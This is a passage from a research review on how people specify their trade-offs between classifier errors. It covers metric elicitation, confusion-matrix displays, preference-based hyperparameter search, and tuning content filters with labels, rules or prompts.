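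| Weight on true positives | Missed cancer compared with false alarm | Participants' later choices predicted | Agreement of accuracy with the metric | Agreement of "fewer missed cancers" with the metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.969 | 31 times as bad | 87%, 100% | 76% | 99% |
| 0.875 | 7 times | 87%, 93%, 93% | 80% | 95% |
| 0.859 | 6.1 times | 87%, 100%, 100% | 80% | 95% |
| 0.672 | 2.0 times | 73% | 89% | 86% |
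| 0.641 | 1.8 times | 87% | 91% | 84% |

The elicited metric predicted all 15 choices for each of two people with a weight of 0.859. Accuracy would be expected to predict about 12 of the 15, and the simple rule about 14. Elicitation probably did better than accuracy for these two people, but its expected lead over the simple rule is less than one question. The test also can hardly detect differences in the size of the weight, because someone who thinks a missed cancer is 7 times as bad as a false alarm would disagree with someone who thinks it is 31 times as bad on only about one random pair in 29.

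We would learn more from pairs of systems on which the simple rule and the cost ratio disagree. Suppose one system misses one fewer cancer than another but raises 15 more false alarms. Someone following the simple rule would choose the first system, while someone with a cost ratio of 7 would choose the second. Ali and colleagues also propose asking people to guess their ratio intuitively, which would provide a baseline for each person.

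*Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), a study in a related field, did include baselines. It is about explanations that tell someone what would have changed a decision, such as a higher income for a refused loan. The researchers interviewed 43 people in two sessions and used pairwise choices from the first to learn how much weight each person gave to each feature. These weights predicted 84% of preferred explanations and improved alignment with people's preferences by 34% over standard measures such as proximity, which favors small changes. The 84% is lower than the 91% for the cancer task, but it is better evidence because it comes with a comparison. However, the weights were for features such as income, not kinds of error.

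### Can people read the matrix?

A person's choice between two confusion matrices says little about what they want if they misread the matrices. *Designing Alternative Representations of Confusion Matrices to Support Non-Expert Public Understanding* (Shen, Jin and colleagues, 2020) studied how people read these tables, using an algorithm that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. In a survey of 102 people, 98% had trouble with terms such as "false positive", and about half couldn't tell in which direction to read the table. One interviewee wondered whether "positive" meant that the algorithm had labeled the defendant high risk or that the defendant had reoffended.

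Shen and colleagues then gave 483 people who had never heard of a confusion matrix one of five displays and asked them 11 questions.

| Display | Average correct, out of 11 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 6.65 |
| Matrix with plain labels, such as "reoffended" | 8.18 |
| Flow chart with plain labels | 8.91 |

Tree diagrams and bar charts with plain labels did not significantly improve the overall score compared with the matrix with plain labels. The hardest questions were about a new case, such as how likely the algorithm is to label a defendant high risk if that defendant won't reoffend. Even with the flow chart, people got only about two of these three questions right.

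People also found the matrix easier with plain labels, and their average rating rose from 2.9 to 5.1 out of 7. They rated the flow chart no easier than the relabeled matrix, although they answered more questions correctly with it. A designer who only asks which display people find easiest could therefore miss the one they understand best.

Ali and colleagues used plain labels and flow charts, but their participants were still uncomfortable with questions about new patients. This may be because the flow chart starts from the classifier's label and leads to the truth, while the questions start from the truth. After a few rounds, participants tended to ignore the bar charts, and some looked only at the false positives and false negatives. Those are enough to choose between two systems, provided the participant can tell the two types of error apart.

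Someone who mixes up the two errors can answer every question consistently and still end up with a weight that is backwards. The search can't detect this. The practice comparison that Ali and colleagues included couldn't either, because one of its systems was worse on both errors, so the right answer is the same even if someone swaps them. They also asked people directly how many patients with cancer a system labeled low risk, which can expose the mistake.

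### Which errors people accept

People may also judge errors differently once they have to deal with them. Kocielnik, Amershi and Bennett (2019), in *Will You Accept an Imperfect AI?*, built a scheduling assistant that highlights sentences in e-mails that seem to ask for a meeting. Clicking a highlight offers a shortcut to the calendar. Each participant handled 20 e-mails with one of two versions, both of which classified half of them correctly. One version made 8 false positives and 2 false negatives, and the other made 2 false positives and 8 false negatives.

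Among the 325 participants in a study by Kocielnik and colleagues, average acceptance was 5.65 out of 7 for the version with more false positives and 5.12 for the version with fewer. Participants also judged the version with more false positives to be 13 percentage points more accurate, although the two were equally accurate. The researchers had expected people to prefer the version with fewer false positives, in line with a common belief among practitioners.

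The researchers attribute this result to the effort of recovering from each error. A user can quickly ignore a wrong highlight, but a missed request means reading the e-mail carefully and entering the meeting by hand. This is plausible, though they didn't test it by making recovery easier or harder. They don't extend the result to systems such as cancer screening, where the severity of the consequences matters more than the user's workload.

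In metric elicitation terms, the two versions trade six false positives for six false negatives. The result therefore shows that a missed request was worse on average than a false highlight, but not by how much. Every participant knew which error was worse with cancer, but here even the researchers guessed wrong. They didn't ask participants beforehand which error they would mind more, so we don't know whether participants would have guessed wrong too.

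Another part of the experiment suggests that satisfaction can be a misleading measure of whether tuning has worked. Before the task, some participants saw a slider for setting the assistant's threshold. Among people who then used the version that missed many requests, average acceptance fell by 0.17 points for those who had seen the slider, compared with 0.81 for those who had seen no introduction. But the slider didn't change the assistant's mistakes, which depended on the version the researchers had assigned. The groups had only 18 and 23 people, but it seems that a control can make people more accepting of a classifier without bringing it closer to what they want.

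*How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) found the same order of preference in a task with much higher stakes. Participants gave an average rating of 95.1 to a system that made no mistakes, 78.8 to one that raised false alarms and 65.3 to one that missed people. Ratings also depended on where the people were relative to the danger zone, which a confusion matrix doesn't record. The preference for avoiding misses isn't universal, however. In *Towards Multi-Stakeholder Evaluation of ML Models* (2025), a study of job matching, some groups of participants put more weight on recall and others on correctly rejecting the "no" cases.

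### When the criteria change

In the cancer task, whether a tumor is malignant doesn't depend on the participant's opinion. For many other classifiers, someone has to decide what counts as a correct answer, and they may change their mind as they look at cases. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, observed this in nine practitioners who were building automatic checks on a language model's output. The model had to pick out named entities, such as companies, from 100 tweets. Each check was a small classifier that passed or failed an output. Participants gave outputs a thumbs up or a thumbs down, and a tool called EvalGen selected the checks that best matched their grades.

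Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. For example, two participants began by failing any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, they wanted to require only that most of the entities were proper nouns. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Shankar and colleagues call these changes "criteria drift" and conclude that people can't fully determine their criteria before judging outputs.

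Another participant twice gave a bad grade to an output they didn't consider bad, to be consistent with earlier grades. In metric elicitation, people who try to be consistent can make a preference look more settled than it is. Some of the agreement in the cancer study could have come from participants sticking to a rule they had adopted during the search.

The study was small, and each session lasted at most 75 minutes. It didn't test whether the later criteria were better or whether participants would have kept to them the following week. It also doesn't show directly that people change how they weigh errors. If someone redefines a good output, the labels change and so does the whole confusion matrix, even if a false positive is still as bad as before. The move from "all" to "most" proper nouns could be a new definition or a greater tolerance for small mistakes, and we can't tell which from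 a thumbs up.

EvalGen limited how many good outputs a check could wrongly fail, and it used the same limit for every criterion. One participant wanted a separate limit for each criterion, because some failures were tolerable and others were not.

### What stays the same over time

Ali and colleagues tested each metric immediately after recovering it, so their study doesn't show how long a preference lasts. Two recent studies of other kinds of judgment followed people for longer. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, asked 63 researchers to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The team included one idea in both rounds without telling the participants. The average score for this idea rose by 0.44 points out of 10, which was not statistically significant, but individual scores were quite unstable, with a reliability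 of 0.59 on a scale where 1 means perfect repetition. One person's score would have to change by about 4.4 points before the team could be confident that their opinion had changed.

The relative importance the researchers gave to originality, feasibility, clarity and other qualities stayed stable. Zhang and colleagues also tuned a program to select ideas based on the first round of ratings, but its apparent improvement disappeared once they corrected for changes in how each person scored the repeated idea.

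In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) found that visitors to Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models, became harder to please but on average still preferred the same models. They analyzed 1.26 million votes, using only models that had not changed between May 2023 and August 2024. For the same pair of models, the share of votes for "both are bad" rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, and it also rose among returning voters. But among votes that chose a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024, when most of the votes were cast.

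Both results favor asking people to compare classifiers, as metric elicitation does, over asking them to score classifiers one at a time. They provide less evidence about whether a person's cost ratio is stable, because neither study asked people to trade one kind of error against another, and the average on Chatbot Arena could stay steady even if individuals changed in opposite directions.

### Measuring a preference or helping it form

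Researchers disagree about whether elicitation reveals preferences that people already have. Hiranandani describes a doctor's metric as "innate". On this view, the doctor already has a preferred trade-off, the questions reveal it, and inconsistent answers are noise. The findings of Shankar and colleagues suggest that people work out what they want while looking at results. If so, the questions help to create the preference they are supposed to measure.

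Repeating the search could help show whether people start with a preference or form one as they compare classifiers. If they start with one, a second search that begins with different pairs should end near the same weight, and most contradictions should occur between classifiers that are almost equally good. If they form one along the way, the weight should depend on which pairs they saw first. Ali and colleagues don't report repeating any searches. They noticed that participants took longer over close pairs, but people would do that whether their preference was firm or still forming.

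The interviews fit a position between the two. All ten participants already knew which error was worse, but none had a ratio for how much worse. A preference can therefore have a direction before the search without having an exact size, and a recovered weight of 0.859 looks more precise than anything the person believed.

A designer who thinks the preference already exists mainly needs to reduce noise. The interface should use plain labels and numbers large enough to show real differences. It should repeat a few questions to measure how consistent the person is, and hide the current estimate, which might influence later answers. The result would be a range of cost ratios that a builder can apply to other models.

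If preferences form during exploration, the interface should show cases and a wide range of possible results before users commit to anything. One of Shankar and colleagues' participants thought the tool should make everyone look at 20 examples before choosing criteria. Users also need to be able to revise earlier answers. Several of the nine participants went back to change their grades and were glad they could, but they had to finish the process and start again to add a criterion. ManiMatrix has an undo command, so it suits this way of working better than a binary search does.

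When people can revise their preferences freely, nobody can tell whether a person has learned something, become stricter or lost track. A fixed point of comparison helps, such as the idea that Zhang and colleagues repeated. Chen and colleagues used unchanged models in a similar way. They estimated the monthly drift from votes on other models and subtracted it, which reduced the average rise in "both are bad" votes for a model from 1.40 to 0.19 points a month. A tuning tool could begin every session with the same few pairs of confusion matrices, none of them a close call. If someone's choices on those pairs changed, the builder would know, before adjusting the classifier to match, that the person's preferences had shifted or that the person had misread the display.

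## How do preferences guide the search when several goals compete?

Someone choosing a classifier for a phone may care about its speed, its memory use and the energy used to train it, as well as its errors. Moving a threshold changes only the errors, so the builder has to train a different model to improve the rest. Kapoor and colleagues' users adjusted hyperparameters by clicking on a confusion matrix, but this method can't capture a preference for lower energy use because the matrix shows only classification results. Each new model may take minutes or hours to train, so the builder can't show the person every possible model. A search program therefore has to use the person's preferences to select which models to train.

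### Dominance and the Pareto front

Suppose a builder has trained four versions of a classifier, with up to 100 kWh of energy available for each.

| Model | Accuracy | Training energy |
|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90 kWh |
| B | 90% | 40 kWh |
| C | 85% | 50 kWh |
| D | 70% | 10 kWh |

One model dominates another if it is at least as good on every goal and better on at least one. B dominates C because it is more accurate and took less energy, so a person who cares only about these two goals has no reason to choose C. None of A, B and D dominates another. A is 5 percentage points more accurate than B but took 50 kWh more, and D took 30 kWh less than B but is 20 points less accurate. These three models form the Pareto front, the set of models that no other model dominates.

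The builder can discard C without a preference but needs one to choose among the other three. Some training programs return a front instead of one model and leave that choice to the user. These programs also have hyperparameters, and different values produce different fronts, so whoever tunes them must first decide what makes one front better than another.

### Four ways to score a front

Researchers have proposed many scores for fronts, called quality indicators. *Interactive Hyperparameter Optimization in Multi-Objective Problems via Preference Learning* (Giovanelli, Tornede and colleagues, 2023) uses four common ones. To see how they differ, suppose that other hyperparameters give a second front consisting of E (88% accuracy, 20 kWh), F (87%, 18 kWh) and G (80%, 10 kWh). The table scales error and energy from 0 (ideal) to 1 (worst).

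| Indicator | What it measures | A, B, D | E, F, G | Better value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | Area of all results that some model on the front beats | 0.755 | 0.785 | higher |
| R2 | Distance from the ideal point to the nearest model, counting only the worse of its two goals | 0.30 | 0.18 | lower |
| Spacing | Unevenness of the gaps between models | 0.029 | 0.069 | lower |
| Maximum spread | Distance between the extremes of the front | 0.84 | 0.13 | higher |

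The hypervolume of the first front is the sum of three rectangles. Between errors of 0.05 and 0.10, only A is accurate enough to count, and it leaves 0.10 of the energy unused. From 0.10 to 0.30, B leaves 0.60 unused, and from 0.30 to 1.00, D leaves 0.90. The total is 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.20 × 0.60 + 0.70 × 0.90 = 0.755.

Two indicators favor the first front and two favor the second. A user who might need 95% accuracy would want the first, and one who wants a decent model for little energy would want the second. Both could probably pick the front they prefer by looking at the two. But to set up an ordinary search, they would have to express that preference as an indicator such as "maximum spread" or "R2", which Giovanelli and colleagues argue takes expert knowledge.

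### Learning the indicator from comparisons

Their method works out an indicator from the user's choices, then searches for hyperparameters that do well on it:

1. The program picks a few hyperparameter configurations at random, trains with each, and stores the resulting fronts.
2. The user looks at two fronts at a time and chooses the better one. Eight fronts give 28 pairs.
3. The program fits a utility function, a formula that gives each front a score, to these choices.
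4. An automatic search tool called SMAC looks for the hyperparameters whose front has the highest utility.

For the third step, the program describes a front *P* as a list of numbers, *f*_P, containing the error and energy of each of its models in order of energy. The utility is a weighted sum, *w*·*f*_P, and the program has to find weights *w* that give the preferred front of each pair the higher score. It uses a ranking method called RankSVM, whose usual form minimizes

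½‖*w*‖² + *C* Σ max(0, 1 − *w*·(*f*_P − *f*_Q)),

where the sum runs over all pairs in which the user preferred *P* to *Q*. A pair adds nothing if the preferred front leads by at least 1. If it leads by only 0.4 the loss is 0.6, and if it trails by 0.5 the loss is 1.5. The first term keeps the weights small to limit overfitting, and *C* sets the balance between the two terms.

Giovanelli and colleagues tested this on neural networks with seven hyperparameters, such as the learning rate and the number of layers. They saved each network at several points during training, which gave a front because a network that stops training early uses less energy but is usually less accurate. They estimated energy by assuming that the processor ran at full power throughout, so they were in effect trading accuracy against training time. They used 3 datasets to set up the ranking method and 32 to test the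 whole procedure, with 30 configurations per search.

A program, rather than a person, answered the 28 comparisons according to one of the four indicators. The researchers compared the resulting search with searches that used the same indicator directly, as an expert would, and with searches that used one of the other three.

| Simulated user's indicator | Learned from 28 choices | Right indicator | Wrong indicators |
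|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.52 to 0.77 |
| R2 (lower is better) | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.22 to 0.47 |
| Spacing (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.03 to 0.04 |
| Maximum spread (higher is better) | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.19 to 0.23 |

The learned utility came close to the right indicator every time, and using 140 comparisons instead of 28 made almost no difference. Optimizing the wrong indicator often led to worse results, especially for users who wanted a wide spread. But confusing hypervolume with R2 did no harm, because optimizing either one also gave good results on the other.

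ParEGO, an established search method for several goals, did about as well as the learned utility on hypervolume (0.75) and R2 (0.22) without any user feedback. It did much worse on maximum spread (0.20). Asking for preferences therefore helped mainly users who wanted something other than what a standard search already provides.

The experiment used simulated users who never made a mistake and whose preferences each exactly matched one of four known formulas. It didn't include users whose preferences match no formula, who need the method most. Giovanelli and colleagues also consider two goals the practical limit, because people would struggle to compare fronts in three dimensions. The method produces a well-shaped front, and the user still has to pick a model from it.

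Showing whole trade-off curves may still be an efficient way to learn preferences. *An Interactive Framework for Finding the Optimal Trade-off in Differential Privacy* (2025) deals with the trade-off between a model's accuracy and the privacy of the people in its training data. In one test, asking about carefully chosen hypothetical trade-off curves recovered the preference more accurately than asking about carefully chosen pairs of single options.

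### Learning a score for single models

*Personalized Automated Machine Learning* (Kulbach, Philipp and Thoma, 2020) had earlier used comparisons between individual classifiers. It deals with AutoML, in which a program searches for the whole sequence of data preparation, learning algorithm and hyperparameters. The program needs a metric to optimize, and Kulbach and colleagues observe that many users don't know how choosing precision over F1 will affect the result.

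Their program first runs a one-hour search for each of nine standard scores, including precision, recall and F1, and keeps every classifier tried along the way. The user then chooses between pairs of these classifiers. A neural network called RankNet takes a classifier's standard scores and combines them into one personal score, *s*. It learns by treating

1 / (1 + exp(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)))

as the probability that the user prefers A to B, and adjusting itself to make the user's actual choices as probable as possible. A final search then aims for the personal score.

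The comparisons again came from a simulated user. When this user wanted a high F1, and F1 was not among the network's inputs, the network needed only 100 choices to predict 93% to 98% of further choices on six datasets. But the final search reached an F1 that was, on average, about 5.6 percentage points lower than that of a search that aimed for F1 directly. For a user who wanted accuracy, the gap was 7.4 points.

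Most of the F1 gap came from one dataset, where the search using the personal score reached an F1 of 0.733 and the direct search reached 0.978, even though the network had predicted 98% of that dataset's test choices correctly. Some of this may be luck, since there was one search per condition, but predicting choices is also likely to be easier than guiding a search. Most random pairs contain a clearly better classifier, so a rough score predicts them well, whereas a search needs a score that can distinguish between the best classifiers. The search will also favor any classifier that the learned score overrates. Agreement on random pairs, which Ali and colleagues also used to check their cancer metrics, is therefore weak evidence that a metric is good enough to search with.

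In *Interactive Preference Learning of Utility Functions for Multi-Objective Optimization*, Dewancker, McCourt and Ainsworth (2016) gave each goal its own curve, rising from 0 to 1 as performance improves, and multiplied the curves to get the utility. Users compared pairs of options and could answer "equal". The program never showed a pair in which one option dominated the other, since the answer would be obvious. The researchers tested whether the program could recover the preferences of simulated users with ten questions per goal. They measured success by how similarly the true and learned utilities ranked 10,000 random results, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

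The agreement was 0.90 for a user who wanted a high F1, 0.69 for one who wanted to minimize one goal while keeping another above 0.6, and only 0.33 for one with limits on two of three goals. Such limits are common. For example, an app may have to answer within a tenth of a second. People can usually state their limits directly, so it would make sense to let users type them in and use comparisons only for the remaining trade-offs.

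### Preferential Bayesian optimisation

Giovanelli et al. and Kulbach et al. ask all their questions before the main search begins. Preferential Bayesian optimisation alternates between asking questions and searching, so each answer affects which model the program trains next.

The first is a Gaussian process, which estimates the utility of every possible combination of settings and the uncertainty of each estimate. It assumes that similar settings have similar utilities, so comparing two models also helps estimate the utility of models that nobody has trained yet.

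The second is a probability model for the person's choices. If *g*(A) and *g*(B) are the utilities of two options, the probability of choosing A is

Φ((*g*(A) − *g*(B)) / (√2 λ)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and λ here stands for how noisy the person's answers are. If the two options are equally good, the person picks A half of the time. If A is better by λ the probability is 76%, and if it is better by 2λ it is 92%. The program updates its estimates after each answer but rules nothing out. Later answers can therefore outweigh a slip in the first round, unlike in the binary search used for metric elicitation.

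The third part is a rule for choosing the next pair. A common one, called EUBO, picks the pair with the highest expected value of the better option:

E[max(*g*(A), *g*(B))].

Suppose the best model so far has an estimated utility of 0.70, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The program could compare it with a model estimated at 0.65 with the same standard deviation, or with one estimated at 0.60 with a standard deviation of 0.30. If the estimates are independent, the expected utility of the better option is 0.71 for the first pair and 0.78 for the second. The program chooses the second pair because the uncertain model has a fair chance of being much better than the current best.

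A comparison gives less information than a score. According to *Preferential Bayesian Optimization with Crash Feedback* (2026), the program stays quite uncertain about a model's utility even after a person has compared that model with another. One remedy is to learn from earlier problems. The program in *PABBO* (2025) trains on many past tuning tasks before it starts a new one, and on average it ranked first among the methods tested on a collection of hyperparameter problems. The preferences in that study came from recorded scores, not from people.

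An estimated utility can also lead the search to a model that another model dominates. Ip, Chakrabarty and colleagues (2025), in *User Preference Meets Pareto-Optimality in Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization*, therefore combine the estimated utility with dominance. Their method finds a region the user likes, then makes small changes that improve the goals together until the model is close to the Pareto front. This avoids the work of mapping parts of the front that the user doesn't care about.

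### Feedback in ordinary language

A person who says "speed matters most, and anything above 90% accuracy is fine" has answered many possible comparisons at once. Kobalczyk, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *LILO*, use a language model to turn such remarks into a form that Bayesian optimisation can use. The language model first asks about the person's general goals. Each round then goes as follows:

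1. The optimizer chooses a batch of settings, and the program runs them and records the outcomes, such as accuracy and training time.
2. The language model asks the person questions, two per round in the main tests, and the person answers freely.
3. The language model reads all the answers so far and judges, for up to 64 pairs of outcomes, which one the person would prefer.
4. The program fits a Gaussian process to these judgments, and the optimizer uses it to choose the next batch.

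The language model only interprets the answers, and the optimizer runs the search. Kobalczyk and colleagues also tried having the language model propose the settings. That sometimes gave a good start, but the results hardly improved after that.

The tests of LILO covered ten problems, including car safety, room temperature and two versions of a search through 15,625 neural network designs for classifying images. In one version, the user wanted a small, fast network for a device with little computing power, and in the other, mainly high accuracy. Over eight rounds, LILO generally beat both preferential Bayesian optimisation and a search that received exact utility values for two outcomes per round. Early on, one message in ordinary language helped as much as 8 to 16 comparisons. LILO's advantage shrank in later rounds, and in tests with 16 rounds the other methods caught up and sometimes overtook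 it.

Another language model gave all of the answers. Its instructions described the utility function and tabulated the exact utility of every outcome, and it had to reply like a person without revealing the formula. Kobalczyk and colleagues leave studies with people to future work.

The opening messages, which the researchers wrote themselves, also gave LILO information the other methods lacked. Three of the problems used the same artificial function to generate outcomes and differed only in the user's utility. The table shows the best utility reached after eight rounds.

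| What the opening message stated | LILO | Two comparisons per round | Two exact utilities per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ideal value of every outcome | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| A threshold for every outcome | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| That every outcome should be near 1 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.76 |

LILO had a large lead only where the message revealed the ideal result. This advantage is fair if real users know their ideal result and can describe it, and language is then clearly the better way to give feedback. But someone who knows only which goal matters more, like the participants in Ali and colleagues' cancer study, could tell LILO that much but not what result to aim for, and would still need comparisons to work out their remaining preferences.

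### Tests with real people

No published study seems to have tested these methods with real users tuning a classifier. The closest large study is *Rethinking Opinion Measurement Interfaces for Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*, which Ou, Mayer and colleagues wrote in 2022 and published in 2026. They analyzed data from 360 people, after excluding 275 others to ensure good responses. Half of the participants steered a program that summarizes news articles, and half steered one that adjusts the colors of photographs. Each person used one of six interfaces, which ranged from rating a single result to ranking several, and continued until they were satisfied or had completed 20 rounds.

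People who rated one result at a time went through more rounds than those who compared two. With the summaries, average satisfaction was 57 out of 100 for single ratings, 64 for pairs and 74 for ranking several results with ties allowed. The difference between pairs and rankings was statistically significant, but the difference between single ratings and pairs was not. Ranking took longer per round, though not per result.

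Ou and colleagues recommend asking people to show how far apart the results are as well as rank them. The evidence that this works better than ranking alone is weak. Satisfaction did not differ significantly between the two methods. The paper's summary reports that the optimizer's estimate of utility was higher with the recommended method in both tasks, but the detailed statistics show a significant difference only for photographs, not for summaries.

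Ranking may not work as well for classifiers. A person can compare several photographs at a glance, but comparing several models that differ in errors, speed and energy use requires careful reading. Kulbach and colleagues used pairs because they thought ranking more than two models would be too hard when the user's goal is complex. Better explanations might make the comparison easier. *Comparative Explanations* (Chakraborty, Wirth and Seifert, 2025) adds explanations of how the two options in a pair differ, and reports that participants in a user study reached good results significantly faster with them.

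A study of classifiers could borrow its design from *CUPID in the Model Zoo* (2026), which uses people's choices between pairs of outputs to match them with a text or image generator. In its text study, 41 volunteers used two matching systems side by side without knowing which was which. They then tried the model each system had picked for them and rated both. With a classifier, this last step could show whether a search had fit every answer a person gave but still led to a model they wouldn't use.

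## Is it better to tune by labelling, by rules or by prompts?

Someone who wants to hide unpleasant comments under their videos has to tell a filter what counts as unpleasant and how many good comments they would accept losing to catch one more bad one. With confusion matrices or choices between classifiers, they can specify only the second. People who can't program now have four common ways to adjust a content filter, and most of these methods mix the two.

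| Method | What the person provides | What it changes | Effect on precision and recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity slider | A position on a scale | The decision threshold | More sensitivity raises recall and usually lowers precision |
| Labels | "Keep" or "remove" for single comments | The trained model | Either can move, and the person doesn't choose which |
| Keyword rules | Words, phrases and exceptions | The list of what to remove | A new rule can't lower recall, and an exception can't raise it |
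| Prompt | A description in ordinary language | The instructions to a language model | Depends on how the model interprets the words |

A slider usually comes with a classifier that a platform has already trained to detect something like racism or misogyny. *End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) points out that this approach fails when users define the concept differently or want to filter something new.

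Sliders also need scores that separate good cases from bad ones. *To Facilitate or Not to Facilitate* (2026) tried different thresholds on a classifier that predicts when a facilitator should step into an online discussion. Raising the threshold made recall fall quickly but hardly changed precision. A user who raised it would therefore get fewer interventions, but about the same share of them would be justified.

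### An experiment with 37 non-programmers

Wang and colleagues compared labels, rules and prompts with 37 people who had no programming experience, most of them undergraduates. Participants imagined that their own YouTube videos about gun control had gone viral. The comments were real and came from three videos by a left-leaning news show. Each participant first marked 100 comments as "keep" or "remove", and these marks became the ground truth for that person's filters. They then spent 15 minutes with each of three systems, in random order, working with a separate set of comments:

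- **Labels.** Participants marked comments as "keep" or "remove", and a naive Bayes classifier learned from their answers. After each batch, the program picked the comments whose probability was closest to 0.5, because it was least certain about those.
- **Rules.** Participants listed phrases to remove, required combinations of phrases, and added exceptions. The program suggested similar phrases and could catch spelling variants.
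- **Prompts.** Participants described the kinds of comments they wanted to remove and could add examples. The language model was gpt-4-1106-preview, an OpenAI model from late 2023 that several newer generations have since replaced.

The table shows the average differences between the final filters. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference.

| Comparison | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
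|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts minus labels | +0.205* | +0.074 | +0.141* | −0.003 |
| Prompts minus rules | +0.232* | −0.023 | +0.105* | +0.001 |
| Rules minus labels | −0.027 | +0.097* | +0.036 | −0.004 |

Prompts were also the fastest. On average, participants reached 95% of their best F1 with prompts within five minutes and made little progress after that. The rule filters kept improving, which cut the F1 lead of prompts over rules from 0.155 at five minutes to 0.105 at fifteen. The study ended there, so it doesn't show whether rules would have caught up.

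Precision didn't improve with prompts or rules, partly because of how people used them. Both systems removed a comment if any one rule or description matched it. Participants mostly added new categories of unwanted comments, and found it more demanding to narrow the ones they had. A new category can catch more unwanted comments, but it can't restore a good comment that another category already removes.

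### What the extra recall cost

Prompts had much higher recall than the other methods but the same accuracy, so they must have removed more comments that participants wanted to keep. Participants marked an average of 35 of their 100 comments for removal, so a recall gain of 0.205 over labels means that prompts caught about seven more unwanted comments. For accuracy to stay the same, prompts must also have wrongly removed about seven more comments. Compared with rules, both figures are about eight. These are rough estimates from averages.

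The three methods did about equally well for someone who minds seeing an unwanted comment as much as losing a good one. Prompts were better for someone who minds seeing an unwanted comment more, and worse for someone who minds losing a good one more. One participant in the study worried about ending up in an echo chamber and wanted to see even "crazy" opinions, while another would happily lose a few good posts because there were always more to read. F1 favors prompts because it doesn't count the good comments that a filter leaves alone.

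Wang and colleagues also limited each system to one kind of input to keep the comparison clean, so nobody had a slider for adjusting the classifier's threshold. People who labeled comments could not lower the threshold afterwards, which would have raised recall but also removed more good comments. Part of the difference between labels and prompts may therefore come from the balance each system happened to strike between catching bad comments and keeping good ones, and not from how well it captured the person's preferences.

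### Which preferences suit which method

When participants ranked the systems for use in real life, no system was significantly more popular than another, not even the one with the highest F1. Their interviews suggest that the best choice depends on how clearly someone can say what they want.

Labeling worked best for people who recognized an unwanted comment when they saw it but couldn't describe the pattern. They rated it significantly less mentally demanding and less frustrating than the other two methods. But it annoyed people who already knew what they wanted. One participant wanted to remove calls for violence but couldn't find any to label. Another wondered why they had to make dozens of small decisions to express one simple preference.

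Prompts suited people with clear, general preferences, such as removing hate speech. Such preferences are hard to turn into keywords. One participant tried to write a rule against personal attacks on organizations by combining a list of insults with a list of organizations, but had no way to specify who was insulting whom. Prompts also required people to read fewer comments, which matters when the comments are abusive. People read an average of 53 comments when writing prompts, compared with 133 for labels and 127 for rules.

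Rules were easiest for hiding comments about a specific topic or event. A person upset by news of a bombing could list a few relevant words and know exactly what the filter would hide. With a prompt, the language model might also remove comments about similar events.

Participants found preferences about degree the hardest to put into a prompt. They struggled to get the model to distinguish a mild insult from a harmful attack, or a threat from an innocent use of the word "shoot". Some gave up on general descriptions and listed forbidden words. Others pasted in comments that the filter had misclassified, and were surprised when it still got them wrong. A newer model would probably handle many of these cases better, but people would still have to explain, or show with examples, which comments they consider mild and which harmful, and their criteria can change as they read.

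The participants were students who worked intently on one topic for a single fifteen-minute session. Wang and colleagues designed the study with casual users in mind, people who might correct a filter now and then over several months, so the session was a poor test of how such users would tune a filter.

### Turning labels into prompts

Since participants were already pasting examples into their prompts, a natural next step is to have a program turn examples into better instructions. Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025), in *Promptimizer*, built a system that does this while leaving the decisions to the user:

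1. The user describes what to catch and labels a few comments. The language model classifies each comment five times, with the comments in a different order each time, and the program asks about those on which the answers disagree.
2. The language model suggests a reason for each mistake, and the program groups similar reasons together.
3. The user chooses a group of mistakes or a single mistake to fix, and can correct the suggested reason.
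4. The language model proposes changes to the prompt. Each one may only add or edit a criterion for "catch" or "do not catch". The program tests the changes on the labeled comments and offers the best ones to the user.

The third step lets people express a preference about errors. Someone who hates losing good comments can fix those mistakes first. They still can't say how many unwanted comments they would accept in return, but they can push the filter towards keeping more good ones.

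In a test with 16 social media users, everyone preferred this to a fully automatic program that rewrote the prompt using only their labels. They found the changes easier to understand, although the work was fairly demanding. The two methods performed about equally well on 100 held-out comments that each participant had labeled, so the benefit was more control and a more readable prompt. Wang and colleagues then gave a version to ten YouTube creators for three weeks. All ten made working filters, and six continued to use the tool or wanted to.

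### Classifiers that read a policy

Companies have the same problem on a larger scale. A traditional moderation classifier is trained on thousands of labeled examples but not on the policy that the labelers followed (OpenAI, *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard*, 2025), so changing the policy requires new labels and new training. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard models instead take a policy as input with each piece of content, then give a decision and their reasoning. A gaming forum could write a policy against discussing cheats and revise it the same afternoon without retraining the model.

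OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) tested the models with several policies at once, counting an answer as correct only if it was right under every policy. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the general model OpenAI built it from. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform these models. Because the models are slow and expensive to run on all content, OpenAI sometimes uses small classifiers to select what its own internal version should examine.

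These models make it easy to change what counts as a violation, but not to set the balance between false positives and false negatives. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* invites users to bring their own "thresholds", but these are part of the written policy, not cutoffs on a numerical score. DynaGuard-8B, one of the models in the *SafePyramid* benchmark (2026), reads a numbered list of rules and answers only "PASS" or "FAIL".

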